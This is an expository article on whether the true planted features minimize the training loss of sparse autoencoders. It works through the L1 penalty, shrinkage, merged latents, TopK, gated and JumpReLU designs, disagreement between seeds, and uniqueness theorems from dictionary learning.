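# Whether true generating features minimize the training loss of sparse autoencoders

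## What it means for planted features to minimize the loss

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model. It rebuilds each snapshot of that activity as a sum of a few directions from a long learned list. Researchers hope these directions are the features the larger network uses, which might include one for legal citations and another for percentages. This is hard to check on a real language model because nobody has an independent list of its features. With synthetic data, an experimenter can choose the feature directions, generate activity from them, train an SAE on the result and check whether the SAE has learned the planted directions.

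Sparse autoencoders are trained to minimize a loss, and they often don't recover the planted directions. This can happen for two reasons. If the planted directions have the lowest loss of any list of directions but training ends somewhere else, that is an optimization failure, and better training should fix it. If some other list has a lower loss than the planted one, that is an objective failure, and even perfect training would return the wrong directions.

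### Why two runs disagree

The distinction bears on why real SAEs trained on the same data learn different features. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, compared SAEs that differed only in the random seed, which sets the starting weights. They trained two SAEs on one layer of Pythia 160M, a small open language model, using the same 8 billion tokens in the same order. Each SAE had about 32,000 latents (a latent is one hidden unit of the SAE, together with its direction). They matched the latents of the two SAEs one to one to maximize average similarity. A latent counted as shared if matching by incoming weights and matching by outgoing weights gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in both cases. By this test, 42% of latents were shared. For SAEs with 131,000 latents trained on the larger Llama 3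 8B, the figure was 30%. When they trained nine SAEs on Pythia, about 35% of the latents in any one of them still had no counterpart in the other eight. Many of these unmatched latents had clear interpretations, so they can't all be dismissed as noise.

Paulo and Belrose suggest that seeds give different results because the loss is not convex and so has many local optima, with each seed ending in a different one. They offered this explanation in their conclusion and did not test it. Some of their other results fit it. For example, longer training raised the overlap between seeds. But the way an SAE enforces sparsity also made a large difference, and SAEs with the classic L1 penalty (explained below) agreed with each other more than the newer TopK kind. This helps reconcile their result with *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (Braun, Taylor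 and colleagues, 2024), which found that its training runs were robust to the seed. Paulo and Belrose point out that the earlier work used L1 penalties and fewer latents.

Local optima are one possible explanation for why runs with different seeds learn different directions. Another is that several lists of directions have exactly the same loss, and the seed determines which one a run learns. The problem might also be in the encoder, the half of the SAE that reads the activity. In *Beyond SAEs*, Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026) suspect that the encoder produces poor codes, and that learning directions from these codes leads different runs to different results. Telling these explanations apart requires knowing the loss of the true features, which can be computed only on planted data, where those features are known.

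### Activations, codes and the loss

When a language model processes a word, each of its layers produces an activation vector x, a list of several hundred or several thousand numbers. SAE researchers assume that x is a weighted sum of feature directions, x = a₁f₁ + a₂f₂ + …, in which most of the weights are zero for any given word. There may be many more features than numbers in x, in which case the directions cannot all be at right angles and some overlap, an arrangement called superposition. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, gives an example with five features of length 1 in a plane, arranged as a regular pentagon so that neighbours are 72° apart. When neighbouring features 1 and 2 both fire at strength 1, the activation is f₁ + f₂, and projecting it back onto f₁ gives 1.31 instead of 1. The extra 0.31 is interference from f₂.

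An SAE's encoder turns an activation x into a code z, a list with one number per latent, most of them zero. In the standard design, the encoder is a single layer, z = ReLU(Wx + b), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The decoder multiplies z by a matrix D, called the dictionary, whose columns are the latents' directions. The product Dz is the rebuilt activation. The true dictionary has the planted features as its columns.

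There are two common measures of how sparse a code is. L0 counts the nonzero entries, and L1 adds up their sizes. The codes (3, 0) and (1.5, 1.5) have the same L1, namely 3, but their L0 is 1 and 2. A low L0 is what people are really after. Unfortunately L0 jumps from one whole number to the next and gives gradient descent no slope to follow, so the classic SAE penalizes L1 in its place. Its loss, averaged over all inputs, is

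½‖x − Dz‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term is the reconstruction error, the second is the L1 penalty, and λ sets the weight of the penalty relative to the error. (TopK SAEs drop the penalty. They keep the k largest entries of the code, set the rest to zero and minimize only the reconstruction error.) Papers scale these terms differently, by factors of two. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) uses twice this loss, which leaves the best dictionary unchanged. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) omits the ½ but still multiplies the penalty by λ, so a coefficient of 0.1 in that paper corresponds to λ = 0.05 here.

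The loss must also account for the length of D's columns. Suppose x = 3d, where d has length 1. A latent with column d and activation 3 reconstructs x perfectly and has a penalty of 3λ. Making the column a hundred times longer and the activation a hundred times smaller leaves the reconstruction unchanged but reduces the penalty to 0.03λ. This rescaling works for any dictionary and can be repeated indefinitely, so the penalty could be made arbitrarily small whichever dictionary was used. The standard remedy is to fix every column of D at length 1, and *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt, 2024) does the same. Some SAEs instead let the columns grow but multiply each activation by its column's length in the penalty. Dorrell shows that this version has the same optima, up to rescaling.

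### Two ways to score a dictionary

The loss depends on both the dictionary and the codes, so the loss of the true dictionary is undefined until we specify how the codes are chosen.

Exact coding finds the non-negative code with the lowest loss for each input separately, however much computation that takes. This is the classical sparse coding problem. Encoder-limited coding allows only codes that a one-layer encoder can produce, using the same W and b for all inputs, chosen to minimize the loss for the given dictionary. The encoder-limited loss is the relevant one for an SAE. It can never be below the dictionary's exact loss, because every code the encoder can produce is also available to exact coding.

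The loss with a one-layer encoder is often higher than the loss with exact coding, as the pentagon shows. Suppose that features sometimes fire alone and sometimes in neighbouring pairs, always at strength 1. For the input f₁ + f₂, exact coding minimizes the loss by using one unit each of f₁ and f₂, minus a small reduction due to the penalty. A one-layer encoder computes w·x + b and clips the result at zero. To report the true strength of feature 1, whose neighbours are f₂ and f₅, it must output 1 for both f₁ and f₁ + f₂, so w·f₂ must be zero. By the same reasoning, w·f₅ must be zero. But f₂ and f₅ point in different directions in a plane, so the only w at right angles to both is w = 0, which gives the same output for every input. No one-layer encoder can therefore report the true strength of feature 1 for every input. O'Neill and colleagues proved a general theorem of this kind and call the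 shortfall the amortisation gap.

The shortfall varies between dictionaries, so the two scores can rank them differently. In a hypothetical example, the true dictionary has a loss of 1.0 under exact coding and the encoder adds 0.5, while a rival dictionary has an exact loss of 1.1 and the encoder adds only 0.1. The rival then has the lower loss in an SAE, 1.2 against 1.5, even though the true dictionary has the lower loss under exact coding.

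Measurements by Choi and colleagues suggest that such differences are not small. They froze the dictionaries of trained SAEs and computed better codes for each input. For a TopK SAE with about 3,000 latents, whose directions matched the planted ones almost perfectly, this raised the share of variance explained from 0.81 to 0.92. For one with about 9,000 latents that had missed nearly all the planted directions, the share rose only from 0.40 to 0.43. The comparison isn't clean, because the SAEs differ in size as well as in dictionary quality, but a one-layer encoder may hurt reconstruction more when the dictionary is good than when it is bad.

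Much of the theory concerns exact coding, which is easier to analyse. In *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, Plascencia (2026) argues that this theory does not necessarily apply to trained SAEs. In his experiments on 256 planted features, training produced neither the true dictionary nor the outcome proved for two features under exact coding. He could not tell whether this was due to the encoder, the larger number of features, the finite sample or the path of training.

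### When two dictionaries count as the same

Reordering the latents does not change the loss, so even an ideal loss has n! global minima for a dictionary with n columns, all of which count as the same answer. Scale is also arbitrary, apart from the rule that fixes each column's length. The claim that the true dictionary minimizes the loss therefore always means the true dictionary up to reordering and rescaling of its columns.

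Theorists can require an exact match on those terms, but experimenters have to choose a threshold. That choice can determine whether a merged latent counts as a match. Paulo and Belrose used a cosine of 0.7, which allows two directions to be 45° apart. A latent that mixes two perpendicular features equally has a cosine of 0.707 with each, so it would just pass as a match for either. Plascencia required 0.95, or about 18°, which would exclude such a latent.

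### Three tests

The most direct test is to build a ground-truth SAE, with the planted features written into its weights by hand, and compare its loss with that of a trained SAE on the same data. If the trained SAE has the lower loss but the wrong latents, the planted features do not minimize the loss, and the failure lies in the objective. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Sparse but Wrong*, found this in SAEs limited to fewer latents per input than the data require. If the ground-truth SAE instead has a lower loss than every trained SAE, those runs were optimization failures, but this does not prove that the planted features minimize the loss, because there may be a still better dictionary that no run found.

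The comparison also has to give the ground-truth SAE a suitable encoder. A common shortcut is to project x onto each planted direction. This recovers the features' strengths correctly when the features are at right angles, as in the main experiments of Chanin and Garriga-Alonso. In the pentagon, it returns 1.31 where it should return 1, so a true dictionary might lose the comparison only because of its encoder.

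In very small cases, one can score every possible dictionary on a fine grid instead of comparing only with trained ones. *Data Whitening Improves Sparse Autoencoder Learning* (Saraswatula and Klindt, 2025) does this for dictionaries with two columns in the plane. It tries 1,024 angles for each column, about a million dictionaries, and maps how sparse a code each one gives. This search can miss a competing dictionary only if it lies between grid points. But each additional column multiplies the number of dictionaries to score by 1,024, even in the plane.

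Another test starts training at the true dictionary and tracks both the latents and the loss. If the latents move away while the loss falls, the true dictionary is not a local minimum, so it cannot be the global one. This does not identify the global minimum, because training settles in the first local minimum it reaches. Drift at a constant loss suggests either that many dictionaries have the same loss or that the optimizer is noisy. The encoder must also start at values that fit the true dictionary, or its early corrections may move the dictionary. If the latents stay in place, the true dictionary is locally stable, but a dictionary with lower loss could still exist far away.

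*Sparse Coding and Autoencoders* (2017) contains a forerunner of this test. It checks whether the true dictionary might be a local minimum by reporting the average gradient at 200 random points close to it and plotting the loss along a random line. With thousands of possible directions, a random line can easily miss the few that lower the loss.

A proof can rule out every alternative to the true dictionary at once, which no number of training runs can do, but it needs assumptions, such as that there are only two features, that coding is exact, or that features fire independently. Dorrell makes minimal assumptions about the data and derives conditions that any local optimum under exact coding must satisfy. A true dictionary that violates these conditions is not optimal, but satisfying them does not guarantee optimality. In September 2026, Levine still listed as open the problem of determining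 when every minimizer is the true dictionary for features that tend to fire together.

### Three verdicts, and what they imply about seeds

If the dictionary of true features has a strictly lower loss than every other dictionary, then whenever two seeds produce different dictionaries, at least one run got stuck short of the minimum, as Paulo and Belrose suppose. Better optimizers and repeated restarts are then worthwhile, and we can choose between runs by keeping the one with the lowest loss.

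If two solutions tie on loss, that rule cannot choose between them. The clearest case is a pair of features that always fire together, which, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes, no reconstruction objective can reliably separate without further assumptions. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) propose that a broader kind of tie explains why SAEs trained from different seeds disagree. They planted 100 features in 32 dimensions, 80 pointing in any direction and 20 confined to a single plane, and trained TopK SAEs from many seeds. The 80 were recovered in nearly every run. Latents for the other 20 reappeared in only about a quarter of runs, although the region those latents covered was similar across runs. In effect, each run learned different directions within the same plane. A tie would produce this result, but a very small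 difference in loss that training never resolves would look much the same.

The same authors trained SAEs on GPT-2 and measured the share of latents that reappear in at most 5% of other runs. In their main TopK setting, this share fell as training went from 10 million to 10 billion tokens, then levelled off at about 8%. So too little training doesn't explain all of the disagreement between runs. The rest could come from runs stuck in local optima, which longer training wouldn't free, or from different solutions that tie on loss, and the plateau is consistent with both. With the L1 penalty, the share was below 1%.

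That last figure would be good news for the L1 loss if the true dictionary always had the lowest loss. If another dictionary has a lower loss, every seed may find that same wrong dictionary. Agreement between runs is then no evidence of correctness, and the run with the lowest loss is the wrong one to keep. Choi and colleagues found, across several methods and 16 synthetic settings, that agreement between seeds correlated strongly (0.90) with recovery of the planted dictionary. But in their data each feature fires independently of the others. A wrong dictionary can lower the loss most when features fire together, because one latent can then represent two features, and their result is little evidence about that case.

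## How the L1 penalty scores one feature, and two that fire together

The smallest case has one planted feature f, of length 1, which fires at strength 1, and one latent that points in exactly the same direction. When the feature fires, the input is x = f. If the latent's activation is z, the reconstruction is zf and the loss is

½(1 − z)² + λz

At z = 1 the reconstruction is perfect and the loss is λ. Reducing z by a small amount δ lowers the penalty by λδ but raises the error by only δ²/2, so a small enough reduction always lowers the loss. The loss is lowest at z = 1 − λ, where it equals λ − λ²/2. For λ = 0.1, the best activation is 0.9, with a loss of 0.095, compared with 0.1 at the true activation.

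The true direction still minimizes the loss, even though the true activation does not, so perfect training would return the right dictionary, with activations that are too small. Suppose the latent points elsewhere and has cosine similarity c with f. Its best activation is then c − λ, and the loss is ½ − ½(c − λ)², which is lowest at c = 1. A latent 20° away from f has a loss of 0.147. This result holds however rare the feature is, because inputs without it add nothing to the loss. It also holds for a one-layer encoder, which gives exactly the best activation when w = f and b = −λ.

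A feature that fires at strength g gets an activation of g − λ, with a loss of λg − λ²/2. The reduction is a fixed amount, so weak features lose a larger share of their activation. With λ = 0.1, a feature of strength 2 loses 5% of its activation and one of strength 0.2 loses half. A feature that never fires more strongly than λ gets no activation. This effect is called shrinkage, and statisticians knew it long before SAEs from the Lasso, a form of regression with the same penalty, whose name stands for "least absolute shrinkage and selection operator".

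### Shrinkage in trained SAEs

Wright and Sharkey (2024) drew attention to the problem in *Addressing feature suppression in SAEs*, using an equivalent one-feature calculation. They then trained SAEs with 2,048 latents on each of the six layers of Pythia-70m, a small language model, and compared the length of each reconstruction with that of the original activation. On average, the reconstructions were 84% to 89% as long as the originals in the first five layers and over 99% as long in the last.

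Length is a rough measure of shrinkage, because an SAE that misses part of an activation will produce a shorter reconstruction even if it gets every strength right. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy et al., 2024) proposed a better measure, γ. If all reconstructions are multiplied by the single factor that minimizes the error, γ is the inverse of that factor. Without shrinkage γ is 1, and in the one-feature example with λ = 0.1 it is 0.9. For L1 SAEs trained on a one-layer language model, γ was below 1 and fell further as λ rose.

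Wright and Sharkey also tried a repair, in which they gave each latent a scaling factor and trained these factors and the decoder without the penalty. They had to freeze the encoder because the code stopped being sparse when the encoder trained without a penalty. The repair reduced the reconstruction error by about 9%. Replacing a model's activations with reconstructions makes its predictions worse, and the repair undid about 24% of that damage. Training the scaling factors alone reduced the error by 6% and undid 16% of the damage. The decoder directions moved little, with an average cosine similarity of 0.983 between old and new.

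In the repair, weaker features needed proportionally larger corrections, as the formula predicts. But frequent features also needed larger corrections than rare ones, and frequency has no effect in the one-feature calculation. The formula therefore accounts for only part of the shrinkage in a real SAE. Wright and Sharkey had expected interference between features to distort the activations of rare features, but this would happen in the encoder, which their repair did not change.

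Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) ran a cleaner test in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*. For each input, they kept the dictionary and the set of active latents fixed and recomputed the activation strengths to minimize reconstruction error alone. The strengths rose on average in L1 SAEs but moved in no consistent direction in TopK SAEs, which have no penalty. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, repeated the test on planted features, with about four latents active per input in each SAE. The strengths rose by an average of 22.5% for L1 and changed by −0.05% for TopK. Recomputing them removed 91% of the L1 SAE's reconstruction error and 65% of the TopK SAE's, so the TopK strengths were not optimal either, but they were not systematically too small.

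### Two features on one input

Now suppose two features f₁ and f₂, each of length 1 and at right angles, fire together at strength 1, so the input is x = f₁ + f₂. With the true dictionary, each latent has an activation of 1 − λ, and the loss is twice the one-feature loss, 2λ − λ².

The alternative is a single merged latent m = (f₁ + f₂)/√2, which points halfway between the two features. Since x = √2·m, this is the one-feature case with strength √2, so the activation is √2 − λ and the loss is √2λ − λ²/2. At λ = 0.1, the two solutions compare as follows.

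| | L1 penalty | Reconstruction error | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| True dictionary | 0.180 | 0.010 | 0.190 |
| Merged latent | 0.131 | 0.005 | 0.136 |
| Saving | 0.049 | 0.005 | 0.054 |

The merged dictionary has a lower loss mainly because its L1 penalty is smaller. The path to x along the two true directions follows two sides of a square, a distance of 2, while the path along the merged direction is the diagonal, a distance of about 1.41. The rest of the difference comes from shrinkage. Each active latent falls short by λ, which adds λ²/2 to the error, and the merged dictionary has only one active latent.

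Lowering λ shrinks the difference in loss between the two dictionaries, but the merged latent still has the lower loss. When λ is very small, both dictionaries reconstruct x almost perfectly, so nearly all the remaining loss comes from the penalty, and the true dictionary's loss is still about 41% higher than the merged latent's.

The merged latent m does worse than the true dictionary when f₁ fires alone, because m can reconstruct only half of f₁'s squared length. The loss is 0.316 with m and 0.095 with the true dictionary. The merged latent also fits only one ratio of strengths, so for the input f₁ + ½f₂ its loss is 0.164, compared with 0.140 for the true dictionary. With λ = 0.1, merging lowers the loss on inputs where the features fire together in a nearly fixed proportion.

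A spare latent removes the first weakness. If the dictionary contains all three directions, f₁, f₂ and m, and every feature fires at strength 1, the SAE can use f₁ or f₂ when one feature fires alone and m when both fire. Its loss is then the same as the true dictionary's on single features and 0.054 lower on every pair, however rare pairs are. A one-layer encoder can produce these codes. The f₁ latent can have weights w = f₁ − f₂ and bias b = −λ, which give 1 − λ when f₁ fires alone and zero when both fire. The merged latent can have w = (√2 − λ)(f₁ + f₂) and b = −(√2 − λ), which give zero for a single feature and √2 − λ for the pair.

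Dorrell argues that, under exact coding, whenever two latents with different directions are active on an input, one latent aligned with that input can reconstruct it equally well with a lower L1 penalty. With enough latents, some optimal dictionary therefore has one latent per data point. Till (2024), in *Do sparse autoencoders find “true features”?*, had already argued that the L1 penalty may lead latents to represent common combinations of features instead of the features themselves.

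Shrinkage adds to the loss here and also causes gradient descent to turn the latents away from the true features. With the true dictionary and λ = 0.1, both activations are 0.9, so the reconstruction falls short of the input by 0.1f₁ + 0.1f₂. Gradient descent turns every active latent towards this missing part. The first latent already points along f₁, so on this input it turns towards f₂, and the second turns towards f₁. Without shrinkage, the reconstruction would be exact and neither latent would turn.

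### What gated, TopK and JumpReLU SAEs change

Later SAE designs were largely attempts to remove shrinkage. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues introduced the gated SAE, whose encoder computes two numbers for each latent, a gate value that switches the latent on if positive and the strength it has when on. The L1 penalty applies only to the positive gate values. Like L0, the on-off switch has no slope, so an extra loss term requires the positive gate values to also reconstruct x, using a frozen copy of the decoder. In their experiments γ was close to 1.

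The same work shows that the L1 penalty does harm beyond shrinkage. Rajamanoharan and colleagues took ordinary L1 SAEs, froze their directions and trained only a rescaling and a shift of the activations. This removed the shrinkage but closed only a small part of the gap in reconstruction quality with gated SAEs. The L1 penalty must therefore have affected the directions in the encoder, the decoder or both. The SAEs were trained on a real language model, whose true features are unknown, so there is no way to tell whether the gated SAEs' directions were closer to those features or just better for reconstruction.

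On the input f₁ + f₂, the gated loss is still lower for the merged dictionary. The strengths can be exact, so the main reconstruction error is zero for both dictionaries, but the penalty and the extra term together are the old L1 loss, with the gate values as the code. If both error terms carry the factor ½ used here, the losses are again 0.190 for the true dictionary and 0.136 for the merged one. During training, however, the frozen copy keeps the errors of the shrunken gate values from affecting the decoder. A gated SAE that starts at the true dictionary therefore has no gradient turning its latents towards each other, and can stay there despite the higher loss. In experiments, unfreezing the copy made reconstruction worse.

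TopK SAEs avoid shrinkage, and Bal found that their directions were also better. With about four active latents per input, TopK SAEs recovered all 22 of the planted features that his toy network represented well, in each of three runs, while L1 SAEs recovered 77% on average. But his features fire independently and rarely, so the experiment provides little evidence about pairs that usually fire together.

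For f₁ + f₂, the TopK loss depends on k. With k = 2, both dictionaries reconstruct the input perfectly and have zero loss. With k = 1, the true dictionary has to leave out one feature and has a loss of 0.5, while the merged latent still has zero loss. The same thing happens with larger k when an input contains more than k features, because merging two of them frees a place for a third. Gao and colleagues point out that, in the extreme case of unlimited latents and k = 1, an SAE could cover the whole space with directions and reconstruct everything perfectly with no structure in its dictionary.

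JumpReLU SAEs replace the encoder's ReLU with a function that sets values below a threshold to zero and leaves larger values unchanged. Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) explain in *Jumping Ahead* that an encoder often gives small positive values for features that are absent. An ordinary ReLU can remove these only with a more negative bias, which also reduces the activations of features that are present. A threshold removes them without that reduction. The paper also replaces the L1 penalty with λ times L0, so each active latent adds λ to the loss whatever its strength.

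Under an L0 penalty, two active latents add 2λ to the loss and one adds λ. Both dictionaries reconstruct f₁ + f₂ exactly, so at λ = 0.1 the losses are 0.2 and 0.1. Merging therefore halves the loss, a larger relative reduction than the 28% under L1. The reduction is always half under L0, whereas under L1 it depends on the angle between the features.

As with gates, the penalty does not act on the directions. It trains only the thresholds, while the other weights are trained only to reconstruct the input. The L0 term has no slope for an individual input, but its average over many inputs changes smoothly as a threshold moves, and the training method estimates that slope from activations close to the threshold. The penalty can still push directions to merge indirectly. Dropping a lone activation of strength g adds g²/2 to the error and lowers the penalty by λ, so at λ = 0.1 dropping any activation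 weaker than about 0.45 reduces the loss. If f₂ fires at 0.3 alongside a strong f₁, the threshold sets f₂'s latent to zero, the reconstruction misses 0.3f₂, and f₁'s latent turns towards f₂ to compensate.

These designs have largely replaced the L1 penalty. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso describe JumpReLU and BatchTopK as the state of the art. BatchTopK applies the TopK limit to a whole batch of inputs instead of to each one. *Thinking vs. NoThinking*, an August 2026 study of reasoning in language models, used TopK to avoid shrinkage.

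Merging features into one latent lowers the loss under an L0 penalty only if it reduces the penalty by more than any reconstruction error it adds. *HiPACE* (2026) derives this condition for k features that fire together, each consisting of a shared direction plus an individual part of size α. Separate latents reconstruct the input exactly and incur a penalty of λk. One latent along the shared direction incurs a penalty of λ and leaves an error of α²k, so it has the lower loss when λ(k − 1) > α²k. For f₁ + f₂ at equal strengths, the merged latent leaves no error, so it has the lower loss for any positive λ.

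## Independent features that are rarely active

A merged latent lowers the loss only on inputs where its features fire together. Independent features that are rarely active seldom fire together, and SAEs usually recover such features when experimenters build them into the training data.

### Experiments that recover the planted features

Sharkey, Braun and Millidge ran an early test in 2022 in Conjecture's *[Interim research report] Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*. They planted twice as many random directions as the activations had dimensions, with only a few active on each input, and trained an SAE with an L1 penalty. They measured recovery by finding each planted feature's cosine similarity to its closest latent and averaging the results. Recovery was best for penalty coefficients between about 0.03 and 0.3. With a much smaller penalty, the SAE could reconstruct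 the data well using the wrong directions, and with a much larger one, too few latents fired. They were slightly surprised by the success, because they had thought an SAE might reconstruct well without finding the planted features.

Sharkey and his co-workers gave the features in this test random correlations and made some fire more often than others, so recovery evidently doesn't require the features to be fully independent or equally frequent.

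Recovery also stayed almost complete when the SAE had up to eight times as many latents as there were features. But the score uses only the best match for each planted feature, so some of the spare latents could have pointed along the sum of two features without affecting it. The high recovery is therefore compatible with the earlier result that such a latent can lower the loss, however rarely the two features fire together.

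Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, ran a simpler test as a control. They planted four features at right angles in 50 dimensions, each firing at strength 1. Feature 0 fired on 25% of inputs and the other three on 5% each, all independently. They trained an SAE with four latents on 100 million activations, with an L1 coefficient of 0.00003. It learned one latent per feature, and the decoder directions matched the planted ones. (When they made feature 1 fire only alongside feature 0, the SAE no longer recovered feature 1's direction.)

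These results show that training can reach the planted features, but another dictionary might still have a lower loss. When the features are at right angles, we can calculate the loss of an obvious alternative by hand.

### Replacing one feature with a merged latent

In a simple example, two orthogonal features f₁ and f₂ each fire with strength 1 when active, and the SAE has exactly two latents. The true dictionary contains f₁ and f₂. The alternative keeps f₁ but replaces f₂ with the merged latent m = (f₁ + f₂)/√2. Both dictionaries have zero loss when neither feature fires, so the comparison depends on inputs where only f₁ fires, only f₂ fires, or both fire.

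When f₁ fires alone, both dictionaries use the f₁ latent and have the same loss.

When both features fire, the rival uses only m. As before, its loss is then √2λ − λ²/2 instead of 2λ − λ², a reduction of (2 − √2)λ − λ²/2, or about 0.586λ − 0.5λ².

When f₂ fires alone, the true dictionary has the one-feature loss, λ − λ²/2. The rival has to use m, whose cosine similarity with f₂ is 1/√2. Its loss by the one-feature formula is ½ − ½(1/√2 − λ)², which expands to 0.25 + 0.707λ − 0.5λ². This is higher than the true dictionary's loss by 0.25 − 0.293λ.

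At λ = 0.1, the losses are as follows.

| Input | True dictionary | Rival | Rival minus true |
|---|---|---|---|
| f₁ alone | 0.095 | 0.095 | 0 |
| f₁ and f₂ | 0.190 | 0.136 | −0.054 |
| f₂ alone | 0.095 | 0.316 | +0.221 |

The rival does badly when f₂ appears alone. Since f₂ = √2m − f₁, an exact reconstruction would need a negative activation for f₁, which a ReLU encoder cannot produce. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) illustrates the problem with a small vocabulary. Someone who sees a tree beside a sidewalk every day might invent the word "sidewalktree". To describe a tree on its own, they would then have to say "sidewalktree" and "nosidewalk" instead of just "tree".

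Which dictionary has the lower average loss depends on how common each kind of input is. Let p₁₁ be the share of inputs on which both features fire and p₀₁ the share on which f₂ fires alone. The rival has the lower loss only if

p₁₁(0.586λ − 0.5λ²) > p₀₁(0.25 − 0.293λ)

At λ = 0.1, this becomes 0.054p₁₁ > 0.221p₀₁, so the two features would have to fire together more than about 4.1 times as often as f₂ fires alone. If they are independent and f₁ fires with probability p₁, the ratio p₁₁/p₀₁ equals p₁/(1 − p₁), which exceeds 4.1 only if f₁ is active more than about 80% of the time. The frequency of f₂ cancels out of the ratio because f₂ is active in both cases.

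The threshold depends on λ because the decrease in loss from the swap is roughly proportional to λ, while the increase stays close to 0.25. The rival has the lower loss once f₁ is active more than about 55% of the time at λ = 0.3, or 98% at λ = 0.01. With the very small penalty that Chanin and colleagues used, this swap would have lowered the loss only if feature 0 had fired on more than 99.99% of inputs, and it fired on 25%.

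A one-layer encoder does not change the comparison, because for these inputs it can produce the best codes for either dictionary. In the rival dictionary, the f₁ latent gets the right activations from weights f₁ − f₂ and bias −λ, and the m latent gets them from weights f₁/√2 + (√2 − λ)f₂ and bias −1/√2.

The inequality rules out only this one alternative. It does not cover dictionaries with spare latents, latents that combine three or more features, or latents rotated by less than 45°.

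### A small tilt towards other features

A small enough turn lowers the average loss, as long as the two features sometimes fire together. Suppose the f₂ latent turns towards f₁ by a small angle θ, in radians. When both features fire, shrinkage leaves the reconstruction short by λ along f₁. The turned latent supplies part of what is missing, which lowers the loss by about λ(1 − λ)θ. When f₂ fires alone, the turn raises the loss by about (1 − λ)θ²/2. For a small enough angle, θ² is negligible compared with θ, so the decrease outweighs the increase on average.

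The best angle is about λp₁₁/p₀₁, which for independent features is λp₁/(1 − p₁). If λ = 0.1 and f₁ fires on 5% of inputs, the angle is about 0.3°. So the true dictionary does not exactly minimize the L1 loss even here, but the minimum is so close that any reasonable matching threshold would count the feature as recovered. At a firing rate of 50%, the angle would be over 5°.

Many SAEs also add a constant vector, the decoder bias, to every reconstruction. If the features are independent, the bias removes the tilt, because it can make up the average shortfall along f₁, which is the same whether or not f₂ is active. But if f₁ tends to fire together with f₂, the shortfall along f₁ is larger than average when f₂ is active, and the f₂ latent still tilts towards f₁.

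### When the sparsest dictionary is unique

However many rivals we check individually, another could have a lower loss. Some theorems cover all rivals at once, and most of these theorems are older than SAEs. The strongest theorems are about L0, so they are most relevant to TopK SAEs.

Hillar and Sommer (2011), in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, studied noiseless data in which each input contains at most k features. They assumed the spark condition, which requires that two different codes, each with at most k active features, never produce the same activation. This condition holds when any 2k of the features are linearly independent. They proved that, given enough varied inputs, any dictionary of the same size that reproduces the data with at most k active latents per input must be the true one, up to the order and scale of its columns.

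The proof is short for k = 1. Each input is then a multiple of a single feature, and a rival dictionary must reproduce it with a single latent, so that latent must point along the same line as the feature. Two features cannot share a latent because the spark condition rules out parallel features. The rival dictionary therefore has one latent along each feature.

The case k = 2 gives some idea of why the result holds, though the proof is much harder for larger k. Inputs that contain features 1 and 2 fill a plane. With enough such inputs, a rival dictionary must have two latents that span this plane, and likewise two that span the plane of features 1 and 3. These planes meet only along feature 1. To cover all such planes with no more latents than there are features, the rival dictionary must have a latent along each feature.

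This argument needs each feature to fire with different sets of other features, but it does not need every possible combination. Garfinkle and Hillar (2016) showed in *On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation* that it is enough if, for every feature, the groups in which it fires have no other member in common. For example, suppose 16 features are arranged in a four-by-four grid, and each row and each column is a group that fires together. Each feature is the only one shared by its row and its column, so these eight groups are enough, out of 1,820 possible groups of four. The condition fails if some feature never fires without a particular other one.

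Garfinkle and Hillar also allowed for noise, and proved that the error in the recovered directions is at most proportional to the noise. Their guarantee also covers the dictionary with the lowest average L0 among those that reconstruct every input to within the noise. The guarantee is weaker if the dictionary has too many columns. In the grid example, where each feature belongs to two groups, one fewer feature is guaranteed to be recovered for each surplus column.

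Peng and colleagues compared the true dictionary with rivals that differ in both size and sparsity. If every combination of K features occurs, with sufficiently varied strengths, no rival can reproduce every input with fewer than K latents per input. A rival with fewer latents in total than the true dictionary must use at least 2K of them on some input. But the rivals must also satisfy a stronger version of the spark condition, which excludes the dictionary containing f₁, f₂ and m because m is a combination of f₁ and f₂. Their theorem therefore doesn't contradict the earlier finding that a spare merged latent can lower the loss.

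These theorems imply that, for a TopK SAE with the right k and number of latents, the planted dictionary has zero loss and every other dictionary has positive loss, assuming exact coding and no noise. The features need not be independent, as long as they are active in varied enough combinations.

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) tested this case in *Position*. They planted 16 features in eight dimensions and generated 50,000 inputs, each with three randomly chosen features active. The TopK SAE had 16 latents and k = 3. They paired latents with features one to one and averaged the absolute cosine similarities of the pairs. The average was 0.97 for the TopK SAE and 0.63 for a standard SAE.

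The gap is larger than it looks, because two random dictionaries with this many directions in only eight dimensions would score roughly 0.6 on this measure. The standard SAE may therefore have learned almost nothing about the planted features. But the data may have put it at a disadvantage. Song and colleagues drew the features' strengths from a Gaussian distribution, so about half were negative, and a ReLU latent cannot be negative. A standard SAE would need two latents pointing in opposite directions to represent each feature, and it had only one per feature. The features were also not very sparse, with three of 16 active. The low score is therefore weak evidence against the L1 loss for rare, positive features.

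The theorem that Song and colleagues cite guarantees uniqueness for a specially constructed set of inputs, which would number 940,800 in this case. Hillar and Sommer also have a result for random inputs. If it carries over from uniform to Gaussian strengths, 50,000 random inputs would be enough to guarantee uniqueness with a probability of at least 95%. For larger dictionaries, both guarantees need an unattainable number of inputs. With 1,000 features and ten active per input, the guarantee for random inputs needs more than 10²⁴, though far fewer may be enough in practice.

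Uniqueness also doesn't explain why training came so close to the planted dictionary. Song and colleagues argue that TopK training favours an encoder that returns the original code exactly. A one-layer encoder cannot do this here because, as in the pentagon, for any given feature, no direction is at right angles to all the others.

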